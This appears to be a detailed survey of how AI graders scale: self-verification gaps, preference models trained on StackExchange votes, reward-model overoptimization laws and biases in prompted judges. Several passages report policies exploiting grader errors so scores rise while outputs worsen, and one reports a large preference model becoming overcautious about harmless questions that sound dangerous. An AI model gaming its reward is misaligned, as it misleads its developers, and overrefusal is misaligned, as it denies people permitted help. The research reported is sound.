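A grader's accuracy does not show whether its verdicts are useful for choosing among answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a measure that does, the generation-verification gap. One model f writes many answers to each question, a grader g checks them, and software discards the ones that g rejects. Then

gap(f, g) = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all answers

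In self-verification, f and g are the same model. For example, suppose a model writes 100 answers, 40 of them right. It then grades them, accepting 30 of the 40 right answers and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 50% are right, compared with 40% of all its answers, so the gap is 10 percentage points.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain one point at most. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain and averages over questions:

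relative gap = gap / (1 − accuracy of all answers)

In the example this is 10 / 60, or about 17%.

Neither version measures grading skill alone. If a is the accuracy of all answers, t the share of right answers that the grader accepts and u the share of wrong answers it accepts, the accuracy of the answers kept is a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × u). The gap is positive whenever t is larger than u, but its size also depends on a. The grader in the example accepts 75% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With the same habits, it would give these results for weaker and stronger solvers:

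| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of answers kept | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 4 points | 5% |
| 40% | 50% | 10 points | 17% |
| 90% | 93% | 3 points | 31% |

The relative gap rises sixfold although the grader has not changed. Larger models solve more problems, so their relative gap should grow somewhat even if they are no better at checking.

### How the gap grows with training computation

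Song and colleagues measured self-verification on GSM8K for six families of pretrained models, with 128 answers to each question. In one method, the grader reasoned step by step and gave a mark from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept answers with at least 8. These are the results for two of the families:

| Model | Accuracy of all answers | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 0.25 | 0.4% |
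| Llama-2 13B | 21.6% | 0.97 | 1.8% |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 3.44 | 12.2% |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −0.01 | −0.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8% | 0.95 | 3.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2% | 2.14 | 6.9% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 1.84 | 5.5% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | 1.69 | 8.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3% | 1.84 | 8.4% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 2.47 | 15.0% |

The relative gap grew fairly steadily with training computation, except for a dip at 7 billion parameters in Qwen-1.5. The researchers conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of computation. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and in Qwen-1.5 it stayed near 2 points from 4 billion parameters upward.

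Better solving explains only part of this growth. Accuracy rose about fourfold from the smallest Llama-2 model to the largest. If grading had stayed as weak as the smallest model's, the relative gap would also have risen about fourfold, but it rose about thirtyfold. That ratio is imprecise because the smallest model's gap is so small, but the largest model was almost certainly better at checking answers as well as at solving problems.

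Song and colleagues also report that the gap was zero or negative under nearly every method for the smallest models (Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B). Their detailed figures clearly support this only for Qwen-1.5. Llama-2 7B gained more than 2 points under some methods, and Qwen-2 0.5B gained up to 4.6.

The method of checking could change the apparent effect of size. Step-by-step checking gave a positive gap for every medium and large model. In the multiple-choice method, the model does no reasoning, and its score is the probability of "Correct" relative to "Incorrect". One version of this method gave Qwen-1.5 a gap of 7.4 points at 7 billion parameters, −5.6 at 14 billion, −2.0 at 32 billion and 4.8 at 72 billion. Someone who used only that version might have concluded that grading gets worse with size and then recovers.

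The effect of checking also depended on the type of problem. On trivia questions, checking changed accuracy by less than one point in almost every Qwen-2 test, whatever the model's size. This fits Luo and colleagues' suggestion that a model cannot catch errors that come from its own false beliefs. On small sudoku puzzles, checking made almost no difference to Qwen-2's accuracy at 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but raised it from 8.8% to 25.8% at 72 billion. Parameter count alone does not explain this apparent threshold, because the previous generation, Qwen-1.5, rose only from 2.0% to 3.3% at the same size.

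When one model checked another, the gap grew with the size of the grader and shrank with the size of the solver, because stronger solvers make subtler errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) likewise finds that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. It also reports that the relation between a grader's own problem-solving ability and its grading performance is linear only on problems of medium difficulty, so a trend with model size measured at one difficulty level may not hold at another.

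The trend also held less reliably after further training. The relative gap no longer grew steadily with compute in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 or the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5. It still did in the chat versions of Llama-2, but that family had only three models. Most graders in use have had such training, so the steady curves from pretrained models may not apply to them.

### Larger graders that accept more wrong answers

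*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and factual questions. Among the 21 models given further training, larger models consistently judged answers more accurately than smaller ones in the same family. They rejected fewer correct answers but often accepted more wrong ones, especially from models in their own family.

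Accuracy can hide this. Suppose that 70% of a solver's answers are right:

| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of verdicts | Accuracy of answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 30% | 70% | 84% |
| Large | 95% | 45% | 83% | 83% |

The larger of these invented graders is right far more often, but a slightly larger share of the answers it marks correct are wrong. It is the better choice for a school that wants to avoid marking good work as wrong, but not for a developer who wants to keep errors out of training data.

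Lu and colleagues measured the usefulness of checking as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, which is the same idea as the gap. Recent models trained to reason, such as Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 family, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers and most from checking those of other model families, possibly because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A large modern model with a small self-verification gap may therefore still be a good grader of other models' work.

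### Many checks per answer

Repeated checking can extract more from the same grader. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question and check each one up to 50 times. They selected the answer with the highest average verdict, and used direct comparisons to settle near-ties. They then repeated the selection with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which cost about a twentieth as much to run, checking the answers that Pro had written. Both models are now several generations old. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly:

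| Test | One answer from Pro | Most common of 200 | Flash selects | Pro selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH, competition mathematics (500) | 426 | 460 | 456 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 119 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 84 | 97 |

On one AIME question, only one of the 200 answers was right, and 124 gave the same wrong number. Pro's checks gave the right answer an average score of 0.98 and the common wrong one 0.36, so Pro chose the right answer, which a majority vote would have missed.

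Pro was a better grader than Flash on all four tests, although Flash came close on AIME, which had only 15 questions. Flash did no better than a simple vote on MATH and only slightly better on LiveBench Math. Each figure comes from a single run. Google has not disclosed the size of either model, so the comparison shows the benefit of a stronger grader rather than a larger one.

Zhao and colleagues also collected pairs of answers that Gemini 1.5 Pro had found hard to check and asked other models which answer in each pair was right. GPT-4o scored 43%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The version of Gemini 2.0 Flash trained to reason at length scored 80%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, another reasoning model, scored 84.5%. The gain from Flash to its reasoning version is hard to attribute to parameter count.

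### A capability threshold reported in 2026

In June 2026 the idea of a minimum size returned. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had models write several answers to logic puzzles and judge each one 16 times. They then trained each model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The puzzles describe people who either always tell the truth or always lie, and a solution counts only if it identifies every person correctly. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with true labels in place of the model's own verdicts:

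| Model | Accuracy before | Trained on own verdicts | Trained on true labels | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |

Qi and colleagues infer a "capability threshold," suggesting that a model needs to solve about 30% of the puzzles before its verdicts contain more signal than noise.

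The threshold applies to the whole procedure, which includes solving and learning as well as grading. Even with perfect labels, the smallest model gained less than 5 points, so better grading could not have helped it much. Exact-match scoring on puzzles with up to eight people also hides small improvements. When the researchers tested grading alone on 100 answers, half of them correct, the 1-billion-parameter model was right 51% of the time and the 4-billion-parameter model 55%. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so these scores don't distinguish the models from each other or from guessing. The models differed more clearly on the 50 correct answers, of which the larger model accepted 26 and the smaller 16.

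The Qwen2.5 result also counts against a fixed size threshold, because that 7-billion-parameter model captured about as little of the possible gain as the 1-billion-parameter Gemma. Qi and colleagues note that other researchers have found gains from similar procedures in models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

A study published a month earlier used the kind of continuous measure that CriticBench lacked. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had five small models answer multiple-choice questions and recorded P(True) for each answer. The table gives the AUROC of these probabilities:

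| Model | ARC Challenge (school science) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.525 | 0.363 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.765 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 0.759 | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.886 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.463 | 0.494 |

Within Qwen2.5, the larger model did better on both tests, and the smaller one already scored well above 0.5 on science questions. Across families, size was a poor predictor of performance, and the largest model did worse than chance. This may be partly because the verdict was read from a single token, which left no room for the lengthy reasoning that model was trained to do. It also answered only 28% of the science questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. Phalod concludes that self-verification has no simple relation to parameter count in these models, but cautions that two sizes from one family are too few to establish a law.

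TruthfulQA was still the harder test for every model except the DeepSeek one, three years after Luo and colleagues found that self-critique on it was at chance level. Prompt wording also mattered more on TruthfulQA. Rewording the request to check the answer raised the smaller Qwen2.5 model's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, which closed more than half of the gap with the larger Qwen2.5 model.

### Small models trained to check answers

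If a threshold belonged to size itself, training a small model to grade should not move it much. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tried this in February 2026 with three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Each model solved mathematics problems and then judged its own solutions, and the researchers rewarded it only for correct verdicts. They gave it equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a constant verdict earned no advantage. Separate copies of the models received the usual training, with rewards for correct solutions. All of them then judged solutions that a different model had written:

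| Model | Accuracy before | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Before this training, the models showed a familiar pattern in which the smallest seemed unable to grade and the larger ones were somewhat able to. Afterward, the smallest model beat the untrained 3-billion-parameter model and came within about two points of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. The difference between the smallest and largest models shrank from 19 points to 7.

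Training the models to solve problems barely changed how well the smallest one judged solutions, made the middle one worse at it and helped the largest. Solving a problem and judging a solution are therefore related but separate skills, so a model's score on mathematics tests is not a safe substitute for testing it as a grader.

The evidence suggests that the size at which a model becomes a useful grader depends on the training method, test and prompt. Within a family, larger models usually judge correctness better, and the 7-billion-parameter model still led after all three had received the same training. But training a model specifically to grade can sharply reduce the size it needs to be useful. Chen and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters. They also tested only mathematics, so it is unclear whether the same training would help as much on factual questions, where a small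 model may lack the necessary knowledge.

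## Graders trained on preferences, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

To train a grader on right and wrong solutions, someone has to establish which ones are right. A cover letter or a piece of advice often has no right answer, so developers train preference models on people's choices instead. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team trained preference models of three sizes on the same 15 million pairs of answers, so the sizes can be compared with the training data held fixed.

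### How a preference model learns from pairs

To build a preference model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, the score. For each training pair, the model scores both answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two scores r₁ and r₂ into a probability that people prefer the first answer:

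P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The loss on the pair is −ln of the probability the model assigns to the answer people preferred. Training adjusts its parameters to lower the average loss.

The two replies to a customer's complaint scored 1.3 and −0.4, a difference of 1.7, which gives the first reply a 0.85 probability of being preferred. The loss is 0.17 if people preferred the first reply and 1.87 if they preferred the second. A model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every pair.

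Only differences matter, since adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 1.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and Zhao recommends judging a preference model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the results of using it. Accuracy and loss can disagree, as in this invented example of two models that give identical verdicts:

| Model | Probability given to its choice | Accuracy | Average loss |
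|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.70 | 70% | 0.61 |
| Overconfident | 0.93 | 70% | 0.85 |

The second model's score differences are about three times as large, so its wrong verdicts greatly increase its loss. It picks the preferred answer 70% of the time, but its loss is still higher than if it gave every answer the same score.

### Fifteen million pairs and three model sizes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) took its pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. In an earlier comparison using a 7-billion-parameter model and 800,000 pairs from each forum, training on StackExchange gave better results than training on Reddit or Quora on all five benchmarks. Training on StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave nearly the same accuracy on general chat preferences as training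 on the whole site (62.9% against 62.8%), so what the models learned from votes was not specific to a topic.

They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. During training, they measured the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets from other sources, so each model has a curve of loss against the number of training pairs. The tests fall into three groups:

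- Adversarial tests (three sets) pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains a planted error, leaves something out or misses the question.
- Objective tests (six sets) pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, in mathematics, programming, science and other knowledge questions, and the following of exact instructions.
- Subjective tests (three sets) use preferences from visitors to Chatbot Arena, trained annotators or GPT-4.

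| Tests | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law |
| Objective | No set improves | Some sets improve slightly, harder ones get worse | All sets improve |
| Subjective | No improvement with more data | No improvement with more data | No improvement with more data |

On the objective tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on simple programming problems and exact instructions, but its loss rose on a harder programming set and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the subjective tests, the two larger models performed about equally well.

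On a harmlessness test, one of the safety tests that the researchers report separately, more training hurt only the largest model. As training continued, loss fell at 1.5 billion parameters, levelled off at 7 billion and rose at 72 billion. Wang and colleagues link the rise to growing caution about harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as one about weapons in a video game.

After about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped. At the same time, its gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the parameters, briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. A cut-off in the metric can't explain a drop in loss, but the drop might not recur with another random seed.

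The drop also does not seem to explain most of the benefit. When the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model saved after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs on smaller preference datasets, the 5-million-pair copy already did substantially better than a model with no StackExchange training.

### Length and formatting

Wang and colleagues suspected that style was hiding improvement on the subjective tests. Many raters favor longer answers, so a grader that stops rewarding length will agree with them less, even if it gets better at judging content.

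They checked this on StackExchange pairs held back from training by measuring how strongly a model's choices correlated with answer length. This correlation fell as models got larger and saw more data, but it remained higher than the voters' own. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer and 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed roughly level while the second kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate grader, with smaller models relying more on length.

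To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues used style control, which replaces the difference in scores with a weighted sum:

R = α × (r₁ − r₂) + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄

The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, lists, headings and bold text. Each is the difference between the answers' values divided by their sum, so answers of 300 and 100 tokens give (300 − 100) / (300 + 100) = 0.5. The researchers then normalize the terms and choose the weights that give the lowest loss on each test set. This gives every grader the raters' taste in style, so the remaining differences between graders mostly reflect content.

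Controlling for style barely changed the results on the trained annotators' labels, but it changed them considerably on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels. With this control, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model except on the GPT-4 labels, where it remained slightly behind. More training data still did not improve the results, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why. Style is only one possible source of conflict, since raters also disagree about content.

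The correction needs labels from the raters in question. A developer who uses the raw scores may see no benefit from the larger model if those raters like long answers.

A further test shows that the choice of reference matters. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter graders each picked the best of 256 answers from a smaller chat model, and other language models then assessed the picks. On Arena Hard, where the assessing models were told to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, the larger grader's picks were clearly better with or without style control. On Alpaca Eval, where they were told only to look for the best output from a human perspective, the advantage was clear only with style control.

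### Is the objective result an emergent ability?

Wang and colleagues describe the results on objective tests as emergent. The exact-match objection does not apply to this loss, but three model sizes with one run each are too few to distinguish a jump from a gradual change. If the tests differed in difficulty, a gradual gain would also produce improvement on no tests, then some, then all. A loss threshold like the one Du and colleagues found could produce the same pattern.

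The 7-billion-parameter model's loss on the hard tests may have risen because the model became overconfident, like the second model in the invented example, rather than because it got worse at choosing answers. Style control partly tests for this, because the weight α shrinks an overconfident grader's score differences. The main trends remained under style control, so overconfidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

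After training on 800,000 StackExchange pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model already averaged 62.1% on five objective sets, where guessing gives 50%. Its scores on the hardest sets did not improve with further training, but that does not show that it lacked the ability altogether.

Wang and colleagues plot accuracy as well as loss for every test set, but they base their case for emergence on loss. Their fine-tuning experiments give exact accuracies for the two larger sizes. The table shows averages over the same five objective sets, calculated from their style-controlled results, and accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes:

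| Training pairs | Objective, 7B | Objective, 72B | Arena votes, 7B | Arena votes, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | 64.4% | 65.5% | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 64.2% | 68.0% | 63.2% | 65.1% |
| 800,000 (RLHFlow) | 68.3% | 73.5% | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 million from StackExchange, then HelpSteer2 | 65.2% | 70.8% | 64.9% | 66.7% |

When trained on 7,000 preference pairs, a grader with ten times as many parameters scored about one point higher on objective tests, though it was slightly worse at mathematics and programming. With 800,000 pairs, the larger grader scored five points higher. Its lead on Arena votes stayed between one and two points across the datasets. A large model's advantage in judging correctness therefore seems to depend on having enough preference data, although the datasets also differ in content and quality.

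The smaller model with 800,000 pairs also beat the larger one with 7,000 on both measures. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes preference models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million pairs that people and language models selected together. In a more extreme case, the 1.7-billion-parameter version beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter preference model on average across seven benchmarks.

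### Similar accuracy, different results in training

Developers use preference models mainly to train other models, and a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may not show how well it does this. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, found a size effect that appeared only in use. Before fine-tuning their graders on human rankings, they trained them to recognize whether two answers came from the same language model. For five sizes from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss on this task followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

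L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowers this loss by about 9%. Two larger versions, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, performed about equally well on tests of human preference. But when the researchers used them to train four chat models, the models trained with the larger grader scored 0.6 to 3.6 points higher on average over 20 benchmarks.

Both of Dou and colleagues' graders also gave better results in these runs than a 72-billion-parameter grader built on WorldPM. The comparison is uneven because their graders received a reference answer to compare each output with, and the WorldPM grader did not.

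### What happens when a model optimizes its score

A model trained against a grader, called the policy, can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, so its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI. Because human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, they used a preference model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They then trained smaller graders, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's judgments.

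The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. This moves the output away from what the policy would normally write. Researchers measure that distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is

K = ln n − (n − 1) / n

For 1,000 answers, K is about 5.9. With d = √K, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score was

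best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors undo it. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α / (2β), where it equals α² / (4β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and return to zero when d is 5. Halving β would double both the peak and the distance at which it occurs.

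Both constants in the best-of-n formula changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could keep α the same at every size and vary only β. A developer could therefore use small proxies to estimate how much optimization a larger one would tolerate. However, Gao and colleagues left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because they performed near chance and did not fit the curves. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and larger ones did not need much less data to improve on this. The researchers note that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this last finding.

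Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, let it choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached. With M for the number of comparisons, the results fitted

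peak gain = a + b × √(ln M)

This form explained 97–99% of the variation at all three sizes when the labels had no noise. It also fitted well for the two smaller proxies when noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted about as well.

Returns to data diminish quickly under this rule. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

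Aouad and colleagues derive a similar rule from a simplified model, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √(min(ln M, K)). Once K exceeds about ln M, moving the policy further from its starting point does not help, because the data cannot show which of the remaining answers are better. The derivation assumes that comparing some answers reveals nothing about the others. The good fit does not confirm this explanation, because real graders generalize to new answers, as these proxies did on the 128 new prompts.

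The formula has no term for model size. Aouad and colleagues fitted a and b separately for each proxy, so their result shows that the data curve has the same shape at three sizes, but it doesn't rule out an effect of size. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov did train policies in their October 2026 paper on creative writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their graders were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained to name the better of two stories instead of scoring each one. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the training labels and rated the resulting policies.

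Larger graders generally produced better policies, even when the grader was larger than the policy. When graders gave only a verdict, 4-billion-parameter policies trained with graders of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had Elo ratings of 1467, 1513 and 1630. At those ratings, the gold model would prefer the story from the policy trained with the largest grader to the story from the one trained with the smallest in about 72% of comparisons. But among graders that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter grader produced a slightly better policy than the 14-billion one (1488 against 1437).

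Accuracy predicted these results poorly. At every size, the reasoning graders agreed with the gold model on fixed pairs of stories more often than the other graders did, but they produced the weaker policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One grader's checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out pairs withstand optimization equally well, but those pairs do not cover the new kinds of answers a policy keeps producing as it trains.

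High ratings from the gold model also did not guarantee good writing. In one verdict-only run, 94% of the stories began with the same line when the policy's rating was at its highest. Raychev and colleagues also used a different language model to compare stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the verdict-only story in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

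## Prompted graders: accuracy and bias by model size

Training a preference model takes thousands of labeled pairs, so many developers prompt a general model to grade instead. They need to know how much a larger model would improve the grades. Several studies have measured this within a single model family and found clear gains on some tasks and none on others.

### Four sizes of Qwen3 on four datasets

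Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared two ways of upgrading a prompted grader. One was to use larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, going from 1.7 to 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other was to use newer releases of a model from the Chinese company MiniMax (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). The Qwen3 series comes close to isolating the effect of size, but the MiniMax series, like other series of successive releases, does not.

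The graders worked on four datasets:

- LLMBar has 419 pairs of answers. In many of them, the worse answer looks appealing but does not follow the instruction.
- PandaLM has 894 pairs on a broad range of topics.
- The Chatbot Arena sample has 1,997 pairs, labeled by the votes of the site's visitors.
- The last dataset has 200 answers to technical questions, each with one of three marks. It comes from a benchmark that Han, Titericz and colleagues introduced in *Judge's Verdict* (2025).

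The table shows the accuracy of the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, with 95% intervals, and of the best grader from any family:

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% (41.6–51.1) | 67.8% (63.2–72.1) | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% (75.1–80.5) | 76.9% (74.0–79.5) | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% (60.4–64.6) | 68.8% (66.7–70.8) | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
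| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% (52.6–66.1) | 53.0% (46.1–59.8) | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The largest model was clearly better on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, accuracy rose by 15 points between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but by only 6 more between 4 and 32 billion.

On PandaLM, the largest model did no better than the smallest, although there was room to improve. MiniMax-M2.7 scored nine points higher, and even the best grader agreed with people less (kappa 0.753) than people agreed with each other (0.920). On Judge's Verdict, the 6.5-point drop is 13 answers, which could easily be chance. Noisy labels may also hide gains there, since the best grader's kappa (0.620) was already higher than the kappa between people (0.562).

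### Why a non-significant step may still be a gain

Yang and colleagues tested each step in a series with McNemar's test, which compares two graders on the same items. The test ignores items that both get right or both get wrong, and counts the items that only the larger grader gets right (b) and those that only the smaller one gets right (c). If the two graders are equally accurate, each counted item is equally likely to fall in either group. The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b to c.

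They ran 18 such tests, nine for each series. At the usual 5% level, about one of the 18 would be significant even if no upgrade made any difference. So the researchers applied the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/18, the next below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails. Only two steps passed, both from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one on LLMBar and one on Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax step reached the 5% level even without the correction, and neighboring releases differed by at most 2.2 points.

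A step that fails this test may still be an improvement. Suppose that the larger of two graders is truly three points better on LLMBar's 419 pairs, and that exactly one of them is right on 80 of those pairs. The expected split is about 46 to 34 in favor of the larger grader, which gives a p-value of about 0.22. To be the third significant result, the split would have to be at least 54 to 26, a gain of nearly seven points. A true gain of three points would produce such a split only about one time in twenty.

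The six-point gain on LLMBar between 4 and 32 billion parameters may therefore be real. The researchers tested each of the two steps in that range, but not the full range. They also note that they did not formally compare the two series, so the results do not show that a larger model helps more than a newer release.

### Verdicts that change when the answers swap places

Swapping the two answers in each LLMBar pair changed Qwen3 1.7B's verdict in 32.0% of cases. The MiniMax models changed theirs in 11.7% to 14.7% of cases, with the newest release at 14.7%. Padding answers with a harmless, uninformative string produced a measured bias of 54.7% for Qwen3 1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax models.

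Across all eight graders, those with higher accuracy on LLMBar changed fewer verdicts after a swap (correlation −0.957). Part of this relation is arithmetic. If a verdict changes with the order, it is wrong in one of the two orders, so for a grader that changes a share f of its verdicts,

average accuracy over both orders = (share right in both orders) + f / 2

A grader with 90% accuracy can therefore change at most 20% of its verdicts.

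The same formula helps explain the smallest model's errors. If its 46.3% accuracy is typical of both orders, it chose the better answer both times in about 30% of pairs and the worse answer both times in about 38%. Most of its errors would then come from appealing but wrong answers that misled it regardless of position, and averaging over both orders cannot correct those errors.

### Why repeated votes by one grader add little

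If a small grader's errors were random, taking the majority verdict from several runs could be a low-compute substitute for a larger model. When Yang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Majority voting works well only if the votes err independently. The researchers measured how far they did not with an error correlation ρ, which is 0 if one vote's correctness says nothing about another's on the same item, and 1 if all votes on an item are right or wrong together. In their model, a grader with average accuracy p has a different chance of being right on each item, and these chances follow a beta distribution whose spread depends on ρ. For three votes, this works out to

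majority accuracy = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ)

The last factor shrinks quickly as ρ rises. For a grader with 80% accuracy:

| Error correlation ρ | Items on which one of two votes is right and the other wrong | Accuracy of three votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 89.6% |
| 0.30 | 22% | 83.6% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 80.5% |
| 0.95 | 2% | 80.0% |

On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 graders and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax graders. The model's predictions there were typically within a point of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by about eight points. Because of the (2p − 1) term, voting cannot be expected to help a grader with less than 50% accuracy. The smallest grader gained eight pairs out of 419 from five votes, which is probably noise.

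Juries of different models also gained less accuracy than they would have if their errors were independent. In another experiment, two graders debated for up to three rounds. Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% on LLMBar together, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone. The researchers caution that they can't attribute the changes in accuracy to the debate, because the software filled in a verdict whenever it could not read a reply and did not record how often this happened.

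### Planted biases from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

Position and length are only two of the features that can mislead a grader. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, that covers twelve. They started from pairs of answers that people had compared, then planted a cue that favored the worse answer without making it better. For example, they rewrote the worse answer in a more confident tone, or added a note claiming that 90% of people preferred it. When two annotators checked 100 of the rewritten pairs, the better answer was still the better one in 97. The measure of bias is

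bias rate = (correct verdicts that become wrong after the cue) / (verdicts that were correct before it)

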